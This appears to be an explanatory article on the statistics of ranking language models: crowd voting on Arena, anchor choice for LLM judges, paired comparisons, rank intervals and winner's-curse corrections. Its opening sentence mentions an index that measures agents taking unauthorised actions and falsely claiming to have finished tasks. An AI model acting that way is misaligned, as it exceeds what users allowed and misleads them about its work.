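Arena also introduced an Alignment Index in October, which uses agent sessions to measure failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. A user who sees only the final result could easily miss both.

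### A model in place of the crowd

A language model can also act as the voter, which is much faster and cheaper. But comparing every pair of models takes many judgements. With 22 models and 750 prompts, there are 173,250 comparisons. Many benchmarks therefore compare each model only with one fixed opponent, called an anchor.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of anchor matters. They used each of the 22 models as the anchor in turn, on 500 difficult prompts and 250 creative writing prompts from Arena. The table shows some of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

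| Anchor | Kendall's τ with the judge's full comparison | Kendall's τ with Arena's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 |
| Average of all 22 | 0.901 | 0.480 |

The average τ of 0.48 means the judge and Arena's voters put about 74% of the pairs in the same order. With o3 as the anchor, they agreed on only 66%.

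The model the judge rated strongest, o3, was the worst choice of anchor (the model that the others are compared with) because it beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts. If two models both lose to the anchor, the result doesn't show which of them is better. The same is true if both beat a very weak anchor. Two typical models got different results on only 45% of the prompts when compared with o3, but on 61% when compared with o3-mini.

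Separating closely matched models therefore takes many prompts. The researchers calculate that reliably detecting a 55–45 advantage requires 617 prompts on which the two models' results differ. Getting that many would take about 1,010 prompts in total with o3-mini as the anchor and 1,370 with o3, both more than the benchmark has.

A better anchor would not remove most of the disagreement with Arena. The rankings from single anchors were already close to the ranking from the full comparison by the judge, DeepSeek-V3 (average τ of 0.90), but far from the voters' ranking. Part of that gap could come from the prompts, since Arena's overall ranking includes many easier ones. The rest presumably comes from differences in taste or judgement between DeepSeek-V3 and the voters.

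The judge's top-ranked model, o3, is again a reasoning model. On Arena's November 2026 list, which is based on crowd votes, o3 is in 119th place, while GPT-4.5 Preview, an older type of model that answers without extended reasoning, is in 96th. Replacing the crowd with a judge can therefore change which qualities raise a model's rank, as well as the cost of producing the ranking.

### Are the votes wrong?

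The argument that voters are mistaken is strongest for questions with a right answer. If someone asks for the dose of a medicine and prefers a friendly, well-organised answer with the wrong number, the vote is a mistake rather than a matter of taste, because the voter would have chosen differently after checking. The evidence on missed errors and irrelevant citations shows that voters do make such mistakes, which may partly explain the advantage of longer answers.

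Much of what people type into Arena has no single correct answer. Someone who asks for a poem or advice is well placed to judge which answer they wanted. Arena presents the text list as an answer to "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" A model that excels at research mathematics can still be worse at everyday chat if it is curt or misses the point of a casual question. Few of the benchmarks behind the ECI test for these faults.

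Problems with the tests can also explain why their rankings differ from voters' rankings. Some tests have broken items or wrong answer keys, and developers can train models to do well on them. Users may notice no improvement in a model that gains ten points on the ECI this way.

One could separate the two explanations by asking people to vote, showing them a careful fact-check of both answers, and asking them to vote again. Votes that changed would have been mistakes, at least by the voter's own standards, while votes that stayed the same would reflect something the tests don't measure. The 2024 comparison with experts comes closest to this experiment. It suggests that differences in taste caused more disagreement than missed errors did, but it used models that made more obvious mistakes. Current models' errors are probably rarer but harder for a voter to spot, so the balance could now be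 different.

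## How well does each method separate the leading models?

A lead means little unless it is large compared with the random error in the scores. The separation between two models is the gap between their scores divided by the standard error of that gap. If the separation is above 1.96, the 95% interval for the gap excludes zero. Separation has no units, so we can use it to compare a lead in percentage points with one in Arena points or units of ability.

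### Comparing accuracies item by item

Suppose Model A solves 80% of 1,000 items and Model B solves 78%. If they had answered different random items, the standard error of the gap would combine the errors of the two averages:

√(0.8 × 0.2/1,000 + 0.78 × 0.22/1,000) = 0.018.

The separation would be 0.02/0.018, or 1.1, so we couldn't tell the models apart. But they answered the same items, and we can count how often their results differed:

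| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 760 | 40 |
| A wrong | 20 | 180 |

A paired comparison scores each item +1 if only A solved it, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise. The mean is still 0.02, but the variance is only 0.06 − 0.02² = 0.0596. The standard error falls to √(0.0596/1,000) = 0.0077, and the separation rises to 2.6. The same 2-point lead is now significant because most of the luck in the two averages was shared, since an unusually easy set of items would have raised both. The separation is approximately (40 − 20)/√(40 + 20), where 40 is the number of items only A solved and 20 is the number only B solved.

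The improvement is larger when the two models' results are more similar. If the results were unrelated, we would expect A alone to solve 176 items and B alone 156, and the separation would go back to 1.1. Leading models tend to solve and miss many of the same items, so the paired calculation usually helps. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) uses it, as a paired t-test, for every pair of models on a benchmark.

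With the same rate of disagreement, a 2-point gap needs about 570 items to reach a separation of 1.96, compared with about 3,200 for independent samples. But if the true gap is 2 points, a test with 570 items will miss it about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,170 items.

### How many votes does a gap need?

A model that leads another by 10 Arena points should win 51.4% of their direct votes. With n direct votes and no ties, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 0.5/√n. The 95% interval excludes 50% only if 1.96 × 0.5/√n is less than 0.0144, the expected margin above 50%, which takes about 4,600 votes.

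| Lead in Arena points | Win rate | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,500 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,160 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 185 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 45 |

These numbers are large compared with the 1,000 items in the accuracy example, but the two calculations are closely related. Items that both models solve or both miss are like ties. A won two-thirds of the 60 items on which A and B differed, and the same share of votes would give it a lead of about 120 Arena points. Votes between leading models split much more evenly, so it takes more of them to tell which model is better.

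Ties slightly reduce the number of votes needed. If a quarter of votes are ties and each counts as half a win, the results vary less, and 3,500 votes are enough for a 10-point lead. Indirect comparisons need more votes because the errors in both models' scores add up. Arena estimates most gaps this way, using votes against other opponents. Without ties, each model would need about 9,300 votes against well-measured opponents of similar strength, four times as many in total as a direct comparison would need.

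The latest scores come from IT之家's table for 23–29 November 2026. The last column assumes that the errors in the scores are independent.

| Model | Arena score | Votes | Separation from first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 ± 10 | 4,255 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 ± 5 | 28,856 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 ± 8 | 5,611 | 2.3 |
| Muse Wonder | 1,512 ± 6 | 17,102 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 ± 6 | 18,959 | 3.4 |
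| Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 ± 4 | 45,277 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,109 | 4.5 |

None of the nine pairs of neighbours in the top ten has a separation of at least 1.96, although about half of all 45 pairs do. The votes can therefore separate the first few models from the bottom of the top ten, but they can't determine the exact order. A few votes can reverse a lead this small, as *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* showed by removing 0.003% of the votes.

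Most of the uncertainty about first place comes from Carbon, which has few votes. In a slightly earlier version of Arena's table, Argon had 20,779 votes and Carbon had 4,273. Argon has since gained about 8,000 and Carbon none. Even if Argon's score were known exactly, the separation would rise only to 1.4, so more votes for Argon alone would never settle the order.

Two models can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap. Carbon's interval runs from 1,517 to 1,537 and Neon's from 1,504 to 1,520, yet the separation between them is 2.3. Two intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the separation reaches 2.8, which is partly why Arena's rank spreads are so conservative. In the same earlier table, the first two models could each rank from first to third, and the tenth could rank anywhere from fourth to 21st.

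Leaving out ties makes the gaps look bigger without separating the models any better. In a mid-November version of Arena's ranking without ties, Argon led Claude Opus 5.5 by 21 points instead of 15. But the intervals widened from ±5 and ±6 to ±7 and ±8, so the separation was 3.9 instead of 3.8.

### Why a new scale can't rescue a saturated benchmark

The log-odds scale spreads out scores near 100%, but that doesn't necessarily let item response theory separate models that accuracy can't. The table uses a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 items, all with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. It compares pairs of models whose abilities differ by half a unit, treating their errors as independent.

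| Abilities | Accuracies | Standard errors of ability | Separation by accuracy | Separation by ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.5 | 50.0% and 62.2% | 0.06 and 0.07 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| 2 and 2.5 | 88.1% and 92.4% | 0.10 and 0.12 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 4 and 4.5 | 98.2% and 98.9% | 0.24 and 0.30 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 6 and 6.5 | 99.75% and 99.85% | 0.64 and 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ability gap is the same in every row, but its standard error grows because easy items provide little information about strong models. In the last pair, one model would miss only two or three items in 1,000 and the other only one or two. Changing the scale multiplies the gap and its standard error by about the same factor, so the separation hardly changes.

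Item response models have an advantage when items vary in difficulty. The simple formula for independent samples treats that variation as random error, whereas an item response model accounts for it, much as the paired calculation does. Weighting items by discrimination can also help, but neither adjustment helps much if every item is far too easy.

Harder items greatly improve separation. Adding 100 items of difficulty 4 to the benchmark would raise the separation in the third row from 1.3 to 2.2. The same increase would take about 1,800 additional items of difficulty 0.

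The ECI can use new benchmarks in the same way, but the leading models can still score close together. Epoch AI gives a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which corresponds to a separation of only about 0.6.

### Why "which model is best?" needs more than one interval per model

A 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time. If 20 models have independent intervals, the chance that all 20 contain their true values is 36%. This matters when naming the best model, because that means claiming it beats every rival at once.

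The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error equally among the comparisons. With 99 rivals and a total error of 5%, a leader would need a separation of about 3.5 from each rival. At the disagreement rate in the first example, that means a lead of 2.7 percentage points instead of 1.5. A's 2-point lead over B was convincing when they were the only two models, but it wouldn't be if B were one of 99 rivals.

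*The Leaderboard Lottery*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests how often the reported winner is the best model. It resamples the prompts, using data calibrated to the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Depending on the task, the winner was the best model in 0–58% of the resamplings. Rankings from votes showed the same kind of instability in a simulation of Chatbot Arena.

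These percentages matter less to someone who only wants a good model than to a developer who advertises first place as proof of superiority. If 35 models were practically equal, each would come first about 3% of the time, but a user could pick any of them and lose almost nothing in quality.

*The Leaderboard Lottery* proposes reporting a set of plausible winners. Its method, multiple comparisons with the best, uses paired resampling of the prompts to limit the chance of wrongly excluding the best model. Across six calibrated tasks, it kept the best model in the set at least 95% of the time, but the sets contained 8 to 35 models. The method needs only each model's score on each prompt, which leaderboard operators usually have.

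The entry with the top score also tends to have been lucky, as when a developer tests many variants on Arena. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck raised the top score among 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified. They drew 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and ranked the entries on those tasks. They then measured how far the new winner's score exceeded the same entry's score on all 500. After repeating this 5,000 times and adjusting for the smaller sample, they concluded that the top score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high.

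That is more than the typical gain on this benchmark, where the record rose 13 times in 2025 by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points, so some of those records may reflect luck more than progress.

Two entries shared first place in that snapshot. In the repeated draws, they came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-place entry did so 26.4% of the time. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in the leading tier. They used 80% intervals for the ranks, so the tier would probably be larger with the more usual 95% intervals.

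Across 14 benchmarks, the top score was too high by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points, and by more than 1 point on seven of them. On 12 of the 14, the leading tier included more than one model. To check the correction, Xu and colleagues picked winners on half the items and scored them again on the other half. With the correction, the average error in the winner's score fell from 2.38 points to 0.73.

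### Intervals for ranks

Neuhof and Benjamini calculate an interval for each model's rank by counting the rivals that are significantly better or worse. For each model, they adjust for multiple comparisons using Holm's procedure, a refinement of Bonferroni's correction that sorts the comparisons from the strongest evidence to the weakest and relaxes the threshold each time one passes.

One study calculated rank intervals with a statistical guarantee for 45 models in the public dataset of about 140,000 Arena votes. The intervals were the same as Arena's rank spreads for 23 models and wider for nearly all the rest. For GPT-4.1, in 12th place, the interval ran from 9th to 20th, while Arena's spread ran from 10th to 19th. Arena's simpler method therefore gives a reasonable picture of the uncertainty in the rankings, but without the same guarantee.

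Another way to get an interval for each model's rank is to resample the data many times and record the rank each time. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, these intervals contained the true rank 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were. Random noise makes tied models score differently in the original data, and resampling treats part of that noise as a real difference. To reduce this problem, Xu and colleagues draw fewer tasks in each resample than the benchmark contains.

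All these intervals are designed for a single look at the results, after a number of items fixed in advance. In practice, people watch a leaderboard as results arrive and may stop testing when the order looks clear. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranks 200 times during the test. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% made at least one false claim in 30% to 51% of the runs.

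The solution treats evidence as the winnings of imaginary gamblers. For each pair of models, five gamblers start with one unit each and bet between 3% and 50% of their money on every item. A gambler who bets 25% on Model A gains 25% when only A is right, loses 25% when only B is right, and otherwise breaks even. If A is not really better, the chance that the gamblers' average wealth ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, however often anyone checks.

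In the example with 40 items solved only by A and 20 only by B, the gambler who stakes 25% ends with about 24 units, but the five gamblers average 9.3. That is not yet enough to confirm A's lead, although the ordinary paired test accepted it. This method requires stronger evidence because it lets the evaluator check the results at any time. Khosravi and Huo found that this made little difference with a single planned check halfway through a benchmark, where their method confirmed about as many comparisons as the strongest conventional method.

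One betting method ranks several models by starting with every possible order and discarding an order when the average wealth of the bets against it reaches 20 units. The final ranking includes only what all the remaining orders have in common. The method needs all the models to answer the same items in random order, so it doesn't work for adaptive tests or votes.

### Does the lead hold across subjects?

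A benchmark can separate models well on the overall average but poorly on some subjects. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 models separately on each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. In high school macroeconomics the models fell into several distinct groups, but in abstract algebra the test couldn't separate any of them. Their earlier analysis in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* also found that rankings varied substantially between subjects.

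This variation can be summarised by predicting the range of ranks a model would have on a new subject. The method calculates the model's rank interval for each of 47 subjects, sorts the lower and upper ends separately, and takes the 12th lower end and the 36th upper end as the range. This range is guaranteed to contain the model's rank on a new subject at least 45% of the time, so it describes typical performance rather than the worst case.

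Adding questions to each subject makes a model's rank within that subject more certain, but it doesn't reduce the differences in the model's ability between subjects, such as algebra and economics. The predicted range may therefore stay wide however long the benchmark becomes.

*State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, a position paper at ICML 2026, applies a similar test to claims that a model is the best available. It argues that such a claim implies a meaningful lead that is consistent across tasks and doesn't depend on any one dataset. On ten benchmarks from different fields, more than half the comparisons between top models failed at least one of these conditions. A few unusual datasets often produced most of the lead.

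For example, suppose one model loses to another by half a point on nine datasets and wins by 15 points on the tenth. It leads by about 1 point on average, and with enough items that lead could be highly statistically significant. But anyone whose work resembles the first nine datasets should choose the other model. A lead is more likely to fail at least one of several conditions than to fail a particular one, so "more than half" doesn't mean that most leads are worthless. The paper recommends matching the wording of a claim to the evidence, which requires no new experiments.

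### More items, harder items or more votes?

The easiest improvement is to compare models item by item, because the tester already has the results. After that, adding more items of the same kind helps slowly, because the excess in the top score due to luck shrinks only with the square root of the number of items. Cutting that excess on SWE-bench Verified from 0.9 points to 0.3 would take about 4,500 tasks instead of 500.

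When the leading models solve nearly every item, harder items are a more cost-effective way to separate them. In the saturated example, 100 hard items separated the models as well as about 1,800 easy ones, so they would be worth having even if each cost ten times as much to write and run. However, they can't be too far above the models' level, and they need replacing as models improve.

Stopping early can reduce the amount of testing either method needs. Khosravi and Huo's method lets a tester drop a model as soon as the question about it is answered, such as whether it belongs in the top three, and use the remaining tests on models that are still close.

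Generating the answers that people vote on is fairly cheap. Arena lists a median cost per task of $0.05 for Carbon and $0.03 for Argon, so the roughly 9,500 direct votes needed to confirm a 7-point lead would cost about $760 in answers. People's time is harder to get. Claude Fable 5's interval narrowed from ±6 on 17,799 votes in early August to ±5 on 27,189 in early September, according to IT之家's tables, and was ±4 on 45,277 by late November.

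Fable 5 gained about 1,500 votes a week during the autumn. If its interval kept shrinking with the square root of the number of votes, reaching ±2 would take about 136,000 more votes, or 90 weeks at that rate. It could take longer, because one model with 194,909 votes still had an interval of ±3 in a late-October version of Arena's ranking without style control. Showing voters the two closest models side by side would settle their order much sooner than waiting for both scores to become precise.
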